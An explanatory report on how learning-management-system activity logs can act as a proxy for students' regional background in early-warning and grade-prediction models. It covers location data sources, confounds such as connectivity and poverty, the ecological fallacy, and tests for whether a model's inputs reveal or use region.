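# Geographic location as a proxy for regional background in learning-analytics models

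## Learning-analytics models, proxy variables and indirect discrimination

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students and their activity. Universities often use it to predict who is likely to fail a course or drop out, so that an advisor can step in early. Most of the data come from a learning management system (LMS), the website where students open course materials, take quizzes and hand in work. A model using these records may contain no address or postcode and still score students from one part of a country differently from equally able students elsewhere, because where people live affects how and when they get online. Finding out whether a particular model does this requires measurement, and whether the difference amounts to discrimination also depends on the law and on how the university uses the score.

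### From activity log to advisor's dashboard

In *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) built a predictor in the usual way, using public data from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. The dataset has 32,593 records, each for one student in one run of a course. The raw data are a log of clicks and submissions, each dated in days from the start of the course.

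To predict at day 14, the researchers discarded all later entries and summarised the rest as a row of features, the inputs a model uses. These included total clicks, the number of active days, the number of different resources opened, the number of submissions and the average delay in submitting. Adding up the clicks before applying the cutoff would let later information into the features and make the model appear to perform better than it could in week two of a real course. Where a student had no data for a feature, the researchers entered zero. This is a reasonable convention, but it gives a student who spent the fortnight reading downloaded files the same zero as one who did no work.

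The model also needs a label, the recorded outcome it learns to predict. Lê and colleagues labelled passes and distinctions as successful and fails and withdrawals as unsuccessful, with 52.8% of the records in the unsuccessful class. A learning algorithm finds patterns that connect past students' features to their labels, then uses those patterns to predict the probability of an outcome for a new student. The researchers trained a separate model for each week up to day 56. Performance improved over the weeks, markedly around week 3, so a warning in the first week is based on rather little evidence.

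A label such as "non-success" can combine very different outcomes. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario that defines "non-success" to include academic failure, transfer to another institution and withdrawal for lack of money. If students from a poor province leave more often because they run out of money, a model trained on this label will predict a high risk of "failure" for students like them, however good their work.

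A predicted probability has no effect until somebody sets a threshold for acting on it. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, shows that a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors overall, and that the threshold should move when one kind of error is worse than the other. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, give a worked example of an early-alert system. Each week it uses four indicators to give each student a score from 0 to 100: seven days without a log-in, two missing assignments, attendance below 75% and a course average below 70%. Students who score 60 or more appear on an advisor's dashboard, and the advisor should write to them within 48 hours. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 could flag far more students without changing their scores.

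What reaches the advisor is a list of names. McConvey and colleagues describe one with forty students on it, in a composite scene that draws on fieldwork at the Ontario college. One is a nineteen-year-old whom the model flagged largely for her postal code, her funding source and being the first in her family at college. She is managing well. Another student, new to the country and struggling with coursework in his third language, is not on the list, because international students before him completed at high rates. The flag on the first student is a false positive, since she would have succeeded without help, and the missing flag on the second is a false negative. (McConvey and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because their model predicts success.)

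### Proxies and discrimination

A proxy variable stands in for another variable because the two are correlated, as a postcode may stand in for family income in a dropout model. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues call a variable a proxy only if the correlation is high enough for the model to give much the same results, and the same bias, as it would with the demographic variable itself. They note that several variables can act as a proxy together even if none does alone. They also warn against treating every correlated variable as a proxy. For example, poverty may cause absences, but absences also lead to dropout among students who are not poor.

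Regional background means the social, economic, linguistic and cultural setting of the region a student comes from. A student's current address may not reflect it. For example, a student who grew up in a farming province speaking another language may now live in the capital.

Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, as when a university refuses tutoring to applicants of one ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the rule lacks a justification. For example, a university might reserve tutoring for students who log in every day. This could be indirect discrimination if an ethnic minority lives mostly in areas with poor internet connections and daily log-ins are unrelated to who benefits from tutoring. Disparate impact is the US term for a neutral practice's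 unequal effect on a protected group. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, give the example of a college that leaves race out of its admissions decisions but still admits disproportionately few applicants from one racial group. They argue that most unfair algorithms are unintentionally unfair in this way.

A disparity alone does not establish discrimination. If a model flags 30% of students from one region and 20% from another, the first region may have a higher proportion of students who go on to fail, or so few students that a handful of flags accounts for the gap. The group may also lack legal protection. The characteristics that Kizilcec and Lee list for countries like the US and the UK include race, religion, nationality and disability, but not the province someone lives in, so a regional gap may matter in law only if it is connected to a listed trait. Even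 a real gap that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if the institution has a good enough reason for the practice. Tschantz (2022) makes this point in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* about US law, where a business necessity can defeat a disparate-impact claim.

A lawful gap can still be harmful. Kizilcec and Lee call it unfair if students from poor families score lower because they lack study resources, and especially unfair if they score lower because a teacher or a scoring system is biased against them. An assessor who finds a regional gap in predictions needs to know which of these caused it, since better support may fix the first but only a change to the scoring will fix the second.

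### Why deleting the location column may change little

Removing location from a model's inputs is often an inadequate remedy because the remaining features can together reveal a student's region. Suppose two regions have equal numbers of students, and their average weekly clicks differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. A guess at a student's region based on clicks alone would be right about 54% of the time. With n independent, normally distributed features that each differ between the regions by the same fraction of a standard deviation, the best possible guess is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 69% for 25 features and 84% for 100.

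Real log features are not independent. A student with many active days will usually have many clicks too, so the click count adds less information than the formula assumes. Accuracy still rises as features are added, but more slowly. *Classification* makes the argument with browsing histories, where a visit to any one website is weak evidence of a person's gender but a long list of visits is much stronger. If location helped to predict the label while it was in the data, a model trained without it can find the same information across the remaining columns and make nearly the same predictions. This is most plausible with a large set of features, because five or six coarse ones may not hold enough information to infer a student's region.

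A feature can also become a stronger proxy when combined with others. Tschantz gives the example of the language a family speaks at home, which is much stronger evidence of immigration once the country is known. Similarly, log data showing that a student often works at midnight may not indicate a region until the analyst also considers that the student uploads files in many short attempts.

The closest test on student data concerns gender. In *Understanding Utility and Privacy of Demographic Data in Education Technology*, Hasan and Fritz (2022) found that models could infer students' gender from their behaviour in the Open University data, which sort clicks into 20 kinds of activity, so leaving out the gender column did not hide students' gender. Location might be easier to infer, since it affects the internet connection itself, or harder, since there are more regions than genders and some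 have few students. The gender result is a good reason to run the same test on location, but it does not show that models can infer location.

A model may not use everything its inputs could reveal. Tschantz distinguishes between a variable's capacity to recreate a sensitive trait and a model's actual use of that variable. Testing for this difference requires formal definitions. A university that deletes location from its records, rather than only from its model's inputs, can no longer check for such use. Baker and colleagues conclude that demographic variables do more for fairness when used to validate a model than when used as predictors.

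### The two links

LMS data can serve as a proxy for regional background only if students' behaviour in the system carries information about their location, and their location carries information about their background.

The link between behaviour and location has plausible causes. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar point out that a student may be absent online because of offline study, a long commute, a shared device or an unstable connection, and all of these can vary by region. They also vary within regions, and the link may be very weak on a residential campus where everybody uses the same network.

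Inferring students' regional background from their location is difficult because people move and universities select their students. Students who leave a poor province for an expensive university in the capital are seldom typical of that province. Records of where students connect from describe their present circumstances better than their upbringing, while records of where they went to school describe their upbringing better.

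Students' behaviour can correlate weakly with their background even when both correlate moderately with where they now live. If background affects behaviour only through current location, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between behaviour and background is the product of the other two correlations, so 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The product is the wrong estimate if background also affects behaviour directly. For example, a student who learned the language of instruction late may post less in the forum wherever they live. The correlations also don't transfer reliably between institutions, so a university has to test both on its own students. Tschantz gives a hypothetical example of a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in the state of Georgia and strong in Atlanta.

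The assessor should consider separately whether behaviour predicts location and whether location predicts background. If behaviour predicts location but location is a weak indicator of background, the model may penalise students for bad connections. That should be fixed, but it isn't grounds for calling the model biased against people from a certain region. If behaviour does not predict location at all, a gap between regions needs another explanation, such as grading differences between departments.

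### Three uses of a prediction

The harm from an error depends on what the university does with the flag. If it uses the flag to offer help, a student the model misses is harmed most. A student flagged by mistake gets an unnecessary message, which usually does little harm. But *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that a risk label can change how staff treat a student, reduce the support they offer and so bring about the predicted failure.

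When help is scarce, as when one advisor has a list of forty students, it has to be allocated. If tutoring places go to the students with the highest risk scores, a false positive takes a place from someone who needed it, possibly in another region, who will never learn of the mistake. Admissions and scholarships usually favour students with the lowest risk, so a wrongly flagged student loses the place. *Inside the Black Box* (2023), using nationally representative US data from a longitudinal study begun in 2002, found that models with commonly used features predicted success less accurately for racially minoritized students. If such a model underestimates a student's chances, the student might get extra tutoring under the first rule but be rejected under the second.

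*Predicting Early Dropout* (2021) similarly notes that its model can identify promising students as well as those who need a mentor. The paper compares the model's errors by nationality, gender, high-school type and location, and admission grade. False positives differed most by admission grade, a disparity that a check on location alone would have missed. Among students who did not drop out, those with lower admission grades received higher predicted probabilities of dropout.

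When a university or public body uses a prediction to investigate or penalise people, false positives do the most harm because they put innocent people under suspicion. If the model wrongly passes someone over, that person escapes scrutiny and the institution bears the loss. Baker and colleagues imagine a model that predicts involvement in school violence and overstates the risk for one group. Innocent members of that group suffer if the school puts flagged students under surveillance, but students outside the group miss out if it offers flagged students places in an after-school programme. The Dutch checks on student grants, in which distance from the parents' home helped to decide whom to investigate, were a punitive use. A model that had passed an assessment as an advising tool would need a new assessment before it was used punitively.

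The assessment starts by identifying the location groups and what they stand for. It then tests whether location can be inferred from the model's inputs, compares results across regions, and separates useful prediction from the effect of location. Next, it applies the legal tests to these measurements. The last step is to choose what to change in the model or in the support it triggers.

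## Defining location groups and what they stand for

A location group is a set of students who live in, connect from or went to school in the same place. Each definition can put the same student in a different group. For example, a student might have gone to school in a mining town, now rent a room near campus and log in through an employer's network in another city. Which location to use depends on whether the assessor is studying present circumstances or upbringing.

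### Where location data come from

Universities hold a home address for almost every student, but often don't know when the student supplied it. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Calculus Gradient*, studied 68,558 students enrolled at San Antonio's public university between 2014 and 2019, 99.96% of whom had a home ZIP code (a US postcode) on record. To check whether this was a childhood address, Gutiérrez compared it with the ZIP code of the student's high school. About 80% of students had a home address within 10 miles of their old school, but one in twenty had an address more than 208 miles away. Among students whose address was more than 100 miles from their school, 63.6% had a San Antonio address, probably because they had moved to the city and given the university their new address. Home address is therefore least reliable as a childhood address for students who came from far away, who matter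 most in a regional comparison.

A postcode can also cover very different neighbourhoods. The average student's ZIP code in San Antonio spanned about ten census tracts, the small areas for which the US census publishes statistics. Gutiérrez found that assigning each student to the ZIP code's most populous tract would put about four in five students in the wrong tract, and used an average over all the tracts instead.

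A student's recorded previous school doesn't change when they move to university, though boarders may have come from another province. School names usually need matching to an official directory, and the matching can fail more often for some kinds of student than others. Gutiérrez matched 90.7% of the students who had named a Texas high school. An early rule that recognised high schools by their names had dropped combined middle and high schools, which are disproportionately rural and small. The directory also left out private schools, whose students were better off. Of these students, 25.7% received Pell grants, federal grants for students from poorer families, compared with 46.6% of the matched students.

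Each log-in also leaves a network (IP) address, which commercial databases convert into an estimated location. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four of these databases against 37,302 observations with recorded coordinates in 175 countries. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Estimates were more than 100 km out for 9–20% of observations in Europe, 53–61% in Asia and 66–72% in Africa. The main cause is that a database assigns one location to a range of addresses, while mobile operators share addresses among subscribers over a wide area. All four databases had similar errors on mobile networks, so changing supplier doesn't help much.

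Fewer than 1% of the estimates were in the wrong country, so network addresses can usually separate students abroad from students at home. They are much less reliable for identifying a student's province. *IP geolocation accuracy*, a page from MaxMind, one of the four suppliers, gives typical accuracy as 55–80% for the state or province and 20–75% for the city. Nabi and colleagues advise against any claim below the national level for mobile connections or for countries in the worst-affected regions.

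These errors may also be skewed towards the capital. Nabi's *Why IP Geolocation Can't Be Trusted for Mobile Networks* gives the hypothetical example of a speed test in rural Kenya that a database places in Nairobi, 400 km away. If this happens to many students, the capital's group will include people with poor rural connections. A virtual private network (VPN) has a similar effect because it routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. A student at home in the provinces who uses the university's VPN to reach the library will appear to be on campus.

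Students can report their own background, but the question has to be specific. "Where are you from?" could mean a birthplace, the parents' home or the last city the student lived in. *Statistical Challenges in Analyzing Migrant Backgrounds Among University Students* (2025) uses a more precise definition at an Italian university, where students have a migrant background if they hold foreign citizenship, were born abroad or have at least one parent of foreign nationality by birth. The researchers used the university's administrative records and a targeted survey. Researchers studying regional background could ask students where they lived longest before age 18 and where they went to school.

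### When residence and background differ

Students who have moved within a country are hard to identify from official statistics. *Internal migration and education* (2018) examined census data from 57 countries. All 57 recorded whether people currently lived in an urban or rural area, but only 13 recorded this for the place they had moved from. In most of these countries, a university can't use the census to estimate how many of the capital's residents grew up in the countryside, so it has to ask its own students where they grew up.

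Lockdowns changed where students appeared to live. *The Quality of the 2020 Census* (2021) explains that the US census should have counted students living in college residences at those residences, but many had left because of the pandemic and reported living in a household elsewhere. An assessor who compares location groups from 2019 and 2021 could therefore see a large regional shift even if the university recruited the same kinds of students in both years.

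Lockdown records can be better than ordinary ones for studying students' backgrounds. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in Models for Predicting Academic Performance of Filipino Students* (Švábenský, Verger and colleagues, 2024) used data from 2021 and 2022, when students at Ateneo de Manila University had to study from home. The researchers assumed that the region a student connected from was highly indicative of the student's background. This is reasonable for a student who had returned to the family home, but less so if the family had moved to Manila a few years earlier. The assumption would be much weaker for students who attend in person and live near campus.

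A few students connected from several regions, and the researchers assigned each of them to the region they had connected from most often. This rule can favour places with good connections. Suppose a student spends ten weeks in Manila, connecting five times a day, and twenty weeks in a province with unreliable internet, connecting twice a day. The log will contain 350 connections from Manila and 280 from the province, so the student will be assigned to Manila. Counting days instead of connections would reduce this bias, but it would still miss days when the student couldn't get online at all.

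After grouping students by location, the assessor has to work out what the groups stand for. Location can reflect socioeconomic status, connectivity and culture, and each affects the data differently.

### Socioeconomic status

A lack of money makes some students leave, and it can also affect the activity log. A student who works evening shifts may fit all their studying into two late nights a week, which lowers their number of active days.

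Poverty also affects how well schools prepare students. Gutiérrez found that across US school districts, enrolment in Algebra II, a standard high-school course, was almost unrelated to child poverty, but calculus enrolment was lower by over a third of the national average for every additional ten percentage points of child poverty. Within the county that contains San Antonio, child poverty ranges from 7% in one school district to 39% in another.

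The effect of district poverty on any one student's grades may still be small. At the San Antonio university, entrants' mathematics scores were 10.4 points lower, or about 0.15 of a standard deviation, for each standard deviation of poverty in their home district. Students who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics earned grades about 0.26 points higher in quantitative first-year courses. If both relationships were linear and causal, each standard deviation of poverty would lower grades in those courses by about 0.04 points through mathematics scores. The study shows only associations at one university, and poverty could also affect grades in other ways, such as through paid work. But the estimate is a reason to be suspicious of a model that predicts very different grades for students from richer and poorer districts.

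Area-deprivation measures are easy to link to postcodes. In *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025), England's housing and local government ministry (MHCLG) ranks 33,755 small areas from most to least deprived. Ranks give the order of areas but not the size of the differences between them, so moving up 1,000 places may mean a large change in one part of the list and a trivial one in another. MHCLG also warns that new data, methods and boundaries make the results less comparable with earlier editions. An assessor should therefore use a single edition for all cohorts, because a switch between editions could look like a change in the student body.

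*A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes how a US school district built its own measure from five census variables: household income, home ownership, adults' education, the share of people who speak only English and the share of two-parent households. The project team standardised the variables, averaged them and used the result to classify about 40% of students as having lower socioeconomic status. The team acknowledged that this classifies students by where they live, even if their families differ from their neighbours.

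More direct measures, such as household income, grant receipt, parents' education and hours of paid work, also have limitations. The San Antonio university had income figures only for students who applied for financial aid, so a missing figure could mean that a family was rich or that nobody had helped the student with the form. Baker and colleagues note that eligibility for free or cheaper school meals, a common substitute for income in US school data, is an imperfect measure of poverty.

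### Connectivity

Internet access still varies widely by region. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports in *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) that 85% of urban residents worldwide used the internet in 2025, compared with 58% of rural residents. The urban share was 1.1 times the rural share in Europe and 2.6 times in Africa. In low-income countries, only 14% of rural residents were online.

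These figures probably overstate the gap among university students, since anyone taking a course through an LMS must get online somehow. Students also tend to be young, and ITU reports that 82% of people aged 15 to 24 are online, against 72% of everyone else. But counting internet users can miss problems students do have, such as slow connections, expensive data and power cuts. An assessor can use the figures to decide where to look for a problem, but not to work out how many of a university's students have one.

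An outage can change several features at once. Suppose a student opens one reading on the LMS at 7 p.m. every weekday. The log shows five active days, with 24 hours between readings. Then the connection fails from Tuesday morning until Thursday lunchtime. The student studies from printed notes on Tuesday and Wednesday evenings, finishes an essay at 9 p.m. on Wednesday and uploads it at 7 p.m. on Thursday. The log now shows three active days. The average gap has doubled to 48 hours, and its standard deviation has risen from 0 to 24 hours. The essay was due at midnight on Wednesday night, so it is recorded as 19 hours late. The student has done the same amount of work on the same evenings, but a model could treat these changes as signs of poor time management.

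A shared device has subtler effects. If a sibling needs the family laptop during the day, the student may do all their work in one long session at night. Total clicks could stay the same while log-ins fall and the gaps between them grow. If two students use the laptop without switching accounts, the log will record one student's reading under the other's account.

Offline reading can raise the values of some features. Suppose one student opens two files a day for five days, while another downloads all ten on Monday and reads them offline during the week. The first averages two files per active day and the second averages ten. Švábenský and colleagues used features of this kind, including the number of resources a student opened per active day, the gaps between actions and the number of submissions before the deadline. A poor connection can therefore make a student look more or less active,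 depending on the feature and on how the student copes.

The simplest direct measure is to ask students what connection they use, whether they share a device and how often they lose access. An online survey is likely to miss those with the worst connections, so the university should ask at registration or by phone. It could also offer a speed test, although this produces no result while the connection is down. Nabi and colleagues took some of their data from a UNICEF project that runs speed tests in schools with known coordinates.

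Network addresses may be more useful for identifying the type of connection than the location. Nabi and colleagues looked up the company behind each address and classified it as mobile, fixed or satellite. An AI agent did the first pass and a researcher corrected it. They couldn't separate mobile from fixed connections for about a third of the observations, because the company provided both. For the rest, the company's name gives some indication of connection quality even where the database has the wrong province. Some mobile connections are very good, though, so the assessor should compare this classification with students' own reports before relying on it.

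### Culture

Culture can affect which language students study in, whether they ask for help and whether they work alone. Because of these differences, the same logged behavior can mean different things. A student who never asks the software for a hint might be confident, lost, or getting help from someone nearby.

In *Towards Understanding How to Assess Help-Seeking Behavior Across Cultures*, Ogan, Walker and colleagues (2014) tested whether the same help-seeking behaviour predicts learning in different countries. They studied 139 students in the United States, 127 in the Philippines and 85 in Costa Rica, all aged 12 to 14. Each student spent 80 minutes with software that taught them to draw and interpret scatterplots, with a test before and after. The researchers calculated 17 features from the software's logs, such as how often a student asked for help with a poorly known skill and how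 long they paused after a hint. For each country, they built a linear model to predict the improvement in test scores, then applied it to the other two.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual improvement.

| Model built on | Applied to Costa Rica | Applied to the Philippines | Applied to the US |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Costa Rica | 0.534 | 0.051 | 0.151 |
| Philippines | 0.004 | 0.203 | 0.146 |
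| United States | −0.085 | 0.228 | 0.476 |

The US model worked about as well on Philippine students as the Philippine model did, but failed completely in Costa Rica. The figures for each model on its own country are too high because they come from the students used to build it. On held-out students, the correlations fell to 0.462 for Costa Rica, 0.126 for the Philippines and 0.350 for the United States. The Philippine model was therefore weak even in the Philippines, so its failure elsewhere is less informative than the US model's failure in Costa Rica.

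One feature, avoiding asking for help with skills not yet mastered, went with less learning in Costa Rica but seemed to go with more learning in the other two countries. The researchers' main explanation is that Costa Rican students worked together. In earlier studies, students there had left their own computers to solve a problem with classmates and then returned to enter the answer. Much of the help they got would therefore not have appeared in the log.

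This is good evidence that a model can fail in a new setting, but weaker evidence that national culture is the reason. The study had one site in each country, and the Philippine site was in a city of 2.76 million people while the other two were in towns of under 20,000. Ogan and colleagues say the differences could come from socioeconomic status, religion or the habits of a particular classroom. They also tried to explain the results with national survey scores for cultural values. Individualism scores did not fit the results, because the Philippines scored close to Costa Rica, while the help-seeking models grouped the Philippines with the United States.

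Two countries can also be similar in some student behaviours and differ in others. Ogan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model of student carelessness transferred well between the United States and the Philippines. But US students went off-task more often, and Philippine students were more likely to exploit the software's hints to get answers without learning. Such differences can also occur within a country, since later research on an elementary mathematics tutor found that the relationship between help-seeking and results varied with school demographics. The Philippine university's grade models were about equally accurate across regions, but this doesn't show that each behaviour meant the same thing in every region.

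An assessor should be even more careful about treating a region as one culture. The Visayas, the central islands of the Philippines, have several major languages, including Cebuano, Hiligaynon and Waray. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about racial categories. In Seattle, nearly 40% of students recorded as Black or African-American speak a language other than English at home, so the category combines people with very different histories. Predictions based on it will tend to be worst for its least typical members.

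It is better to measure the particular difference that could affect the model. The university can ask students which language they speak at home, which language their school taught in and whether they usually study with others. It could then interview a few students from each group to find out whether the groups use the LMS differently. Ogan and colleagues had at least two researchers taking notes in each session, and without such observation it would be easy to mistake collaboration for inactivity.

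### How grouping changes the answer

Smaller location groups show more regional differences but give less reliable figures. Švábenský and colleagues had location data for 5,714 students, of whom 4,816 were in the capital region and 49 were abroad. The remaining 849 were spread over 16 regions, an average of 53 in each. They merged these regions into three island groups: Luzon outside the capital, the Visayas and Mindanao.

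The merger made the groups large enough to analyse but combined some very different places. The paper lists Cebu among the areas with more wealth and faster internet, and Eastern Visayas among those with more poverty and slower internet. Both belong to the Visayas group. If a model underestimated students in Eastern Visayas and overestimated those in Cebu, the errors could cancel out in the group's average. A study of connectivity would do better to group Cebu with other well-connected areas than with its neighbours.

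Keeping every region separate also makes flag rates for small regions less reliable. Suppose a model flags 20% of students everywhere. In a random sample of 49 students, the flag rate would usually fall between about 9% and 31% by chance. The range would be about 13% to 27% for 138 students, the size of the Mindanao group, and 19% to 21% for the 4,816 students in the capital region. An assessor who compares many small regions will probably find one with an alarming flag rate even if the underlying rate is the same in all of them.

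Small places can also distort an average across regions. Gutiérrez compared child poverty with Algebra II enrolment in 10,425 US school districts. Seven tiny districts had more Algebra II students than resident children, probably because their schools served a wider area. When all districts were weighted equally, enrolment appeared to rise with poverty if these seven were included and to fall if they were excluded. Weighting districts by their number of children gave almost the same result with or without the seven.

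The assessor should choose the groups before looking at the model's results, because it is easy to find a grouping that makes a disparity appear or disappear. It also helps to set a minimum group size and to report results for both the merged groups and the regions inside them, with a range of uncertainty for each. The report should also state how many students have no recorded location. The Philippine data had 272 such students, more than in either the Visayas or the Mindanao group.

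### From regions to individual students

An invented university with 1,000 students shows what a regional difference can and cannot reveal about individuals.

| Region | Good connection | Poor connection | Total | Share with poor connection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital region | 720 | 80 | 800 | 10% |
| Outlying region | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Whole university | 820 | 180 | 1,000 | 18% |

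A student from the outlying region is five times as likely to have a poor connection as one from the capital region. But 80 of the 180 students with poor connections, or 44%, live in the capital region, because so many more students live there. If the university gave deadline extensions to everyone from the outlying region, it would miss those 80 students and give extensions to 100 who have good connections. Asking students about their connections would avoid both errors if they answered accurately.

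Treating a regional average as a fact about each person in the region is a form of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. In this example, region is a poor way to classify students. Guessing that everyone in the outlying region has a poor connection and everyone in the capital region has a good one would be right for 820 students, the same number as guessing that every student at the university has a good connection.

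Correlations can mislead in the same way. The correlation between region and connection quality is exactly 1 when calculated from the two regional averages, as it must be with only two points that differ. It is about 0.42 when calculated from individual students. Region therefore accounts for only about 17% of the variation in connection quality, and the rest is between students in the same region. Similarly, in the San Antonio data, Gutiérrez found that 22% of the variation in entrants' mathematics scores lay between schools and districts, which leaves 78% among students from the same school.

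The fallacy can also lead an assessor to the wrong cause. Suppose 80 of the 200 students in the outlying region miss a deadline. The regional figures would be the same whether all 80 had poor connections or all 80 had good ones, so an assessor who blames the region's poor connections could be wrong. If all 80 had good connections, the cause must be something else, perhaps a clash with local exams or paid work during the harvest. The assessor needs each student's connection quality and submission time, and has to compare the two within each region.

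Errors in the location data would also change the measured gap between the regions. Suppose the university locates students by their network addresses, and the database wrongly places 50 of the outlying region's poorly connected students in the capital because they use mobile internet. The capital group now has 850 students, of whom 130 (15%) have poor connections. The outlying group has 150, of whom 50 (33%) do. The measured gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 18, although nobody's connection has improved.

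## Testing whether a model's inputs reveal location

Based on Tschantz's distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use, an assessor can test whether a model's inputs can reveal a student's region (capacity) and whether its output depends on that information (use). The assessor can measure capacity with only the inputs and a list of students' regions, but needs access to the model to measure use.

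### Capacity and use

A model's inputs will almost always reveal something about location. Tschantz notes that nearly any two interesting variables have at least a weak correlation, so an auditor who treated every correlation as a proxy could flag most of a model's features. The concern is more serious when there is evidence that the model uses the proxy, particularly if that use causes predictions to differ between regions. Auditors need to check the cause separately, because a model might use log-in times and predict lower grades for one region even though a different feature causes the gap.

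Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, use photographs of faces to illustrate that a model's inputs can reveal a characteristic without the model using it. An algorithm could probably predict skin colour from the photographs, but a facial-recognition system built on them doesn't necessarily use this capacity to the disadvantage of a racial group.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, had earlier combined association and influence in one definition. They divide a model into an intermediate calculation and the steps that follow it. The model has proxy use of a protected attribute if the result of some intermediate calculation is strongly associated with the attribute and also influences the final output. Their measure of the association between a result X and an attribute Z is

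1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Z, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The researchers measure influence as the probability that a random person's decision changes when their intermediate result is replaced with another random person's. The analyst sets a threshold for each measure.

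A proxy and the protected attribute must each predict the other. Datta and colleagues argue that almost any protected attribute can be predicted from a large enough set of features, so most models would count as using a proxy if prediction in one direction were enough. Tschantz illustrates an odd consequence of this requirement with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A person's locker predicts their sex, but their sex predicts only which locker room they use, so the locker room counts as a proxy and the individual locker doesn't.

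A model's inputs can reveal a student's region without the model using that information. Suppose a university runs four online sections of a course, A and B for students in the capital and C and D for students in an outlying region, so a student's section reveals their region with certainty. Strict teachers mark A and C, which contain half of each region's students, so the grade model predicts lower marks in those sections. The model uses a student's section only to determine whether the marker is strict, which gives no information about region. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses postcodes in the same harmless way.

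A bank could infer race from postcodes and hide this by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Approvals would no longer be associated with race, but the model would still use postcodes as a proxy. Similar results across regions therefore can't rule out proxy use.

### Training a model to predict region

To test whether the grade model's features can reveal location, the assessor trains a second model to predict each student's region from those features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) proposed an early version of this test, which predicts a protected attribute from the other data. The assessor needs recorded regions for at least a sample of students, so an institution without this data needs another kind of audit.

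The features used to test for location should stop at the same date as the grade model's. Data up to week two may reveal little, while a full semester of logs could reveal a lot. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, found a related effect in Eedi, a dataset of pupils' answers to mathematics questions. They trained a neural network to predict whether a pupil would answer the next question correctly, without including eligibility for financial support in its inputs. In one test, eligible pupils' actual success rate was 10.0 percentage points lower than other pupils'. The network predicted a gap of 6.3 points from 25 previous answers and 8.7 points from 50.

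The assessor should hold out whole students rather than individual rows. The Philippine grade models used 211,945 rows from 5,986 students, or about 35 rows per student. If some of a student's rows were in the training data and others in the test data, a location model could identify the student by their habits and output the region recorded for them in training. It would then score well even if students from the same region had nothing in common. Keeping all of a student's rows on one side of the split prevents this, and the Philippine researchers did so when they tested their grade predictions.

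Students at the same school or in the same course can cause a similar problem. Hounzinhin and colleagues also studied ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor, with pupils grouped by whether their school's results were above or below the median. A model that predicted the group had no detectable predictive value in schools outside its training data. This model predicted school performance rather than location, but a location model could fail in the same way if it learned patterns specific to a few schools. To check whether a model will still be able to infer location over time, an assessor should also train on one year's students and test on the next year's.

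The result also depends on the algorithm. Tschantz gives the example of an attribute equal to the product of two features, which a linear model would recreate poorly. In the Open University data, Hounzinhin and colleagues found that a linear model explained 6.0% of the variation in students' gender, while gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, explained 15.8%. The assessor should try both a simple algorithm and a flexible one, including the type used in the grade model. It also helps to shuffle the region labels among students and repeat the whole procedure many times, which shows what score the location model could achieve by chance.

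### Scoring the location model

Suppose the location model at the invented university names 200 of the 1,000 students as outlying and is right about 120 of them.

| Actual region | Named as outlying | Named as capital | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outlying | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Capital | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All students | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The features reveal more about location than the model's accuracy suggests. The model classifies 840 of 1,000 students correctly, an accuracy of 84%, while always guessing the capital would give 80%. But the model labels 200 students as outlying and is correct for 120 of them, which is 60% of all outlying students. Always guessing the capital would identify none, and picking 200 students at random would identify only about 40.

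Recall is the share of outlying students that the model correctly identifies, and it can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are outlying, and the assessor lowers the threshold so that the model labels 350 students as outlying and is right about 160. Recall rises to 80%, but accuracy drops to 77%, which is worse than the 80% from always guessing the capital. In the Philippine data, 84% of the students with a known location were in the capital region, so a model could be 84% accurate there without having learned anything about location.

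Recall can also mislead, because labelling every student as outlying would give perfect recall. The assessor should report it with the share of capital students wrongly labelled as outlying, which is 10% at the original threshold and 24% at the lower one.

AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. The model gives higher scores to students it rates as more likely to be outlying, and AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen outlying student scores higher than a randomly chosen capital student. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC doesn't depend on the relative sizes of the regions, so the large number of capital students can't inflate it. The AUC estimated from the two thresholds above is about 0.81.

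Even when the AUC is low, a small group of students may be identifiable. If the features identified 20 of the 200 outlying students perfectly and revealed nothing about the rest, the AUC would be only 0.55. Those 20 might all come from one remote district. The assessor could find them by checking the students with the highest scores, all of whom would be outlying.

A small value on the association measure from Datta and colleagues is not evidence that the association is harmless. For the 200 students in the table, the measure is only 0.12 between the model's guesses and the actual regions, even though the model finds 60% of the outlying students.

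### Finding which features reveal region

The assessor should repeat the test for each family of features to find out where the information comes from.

| Feature family | Example | How it could reveal region |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Files opened, forum posts | Students with expensive data may open fewer files |
| Timing | Gaps between log-ins | Power cuts and shared devices affect when students work |
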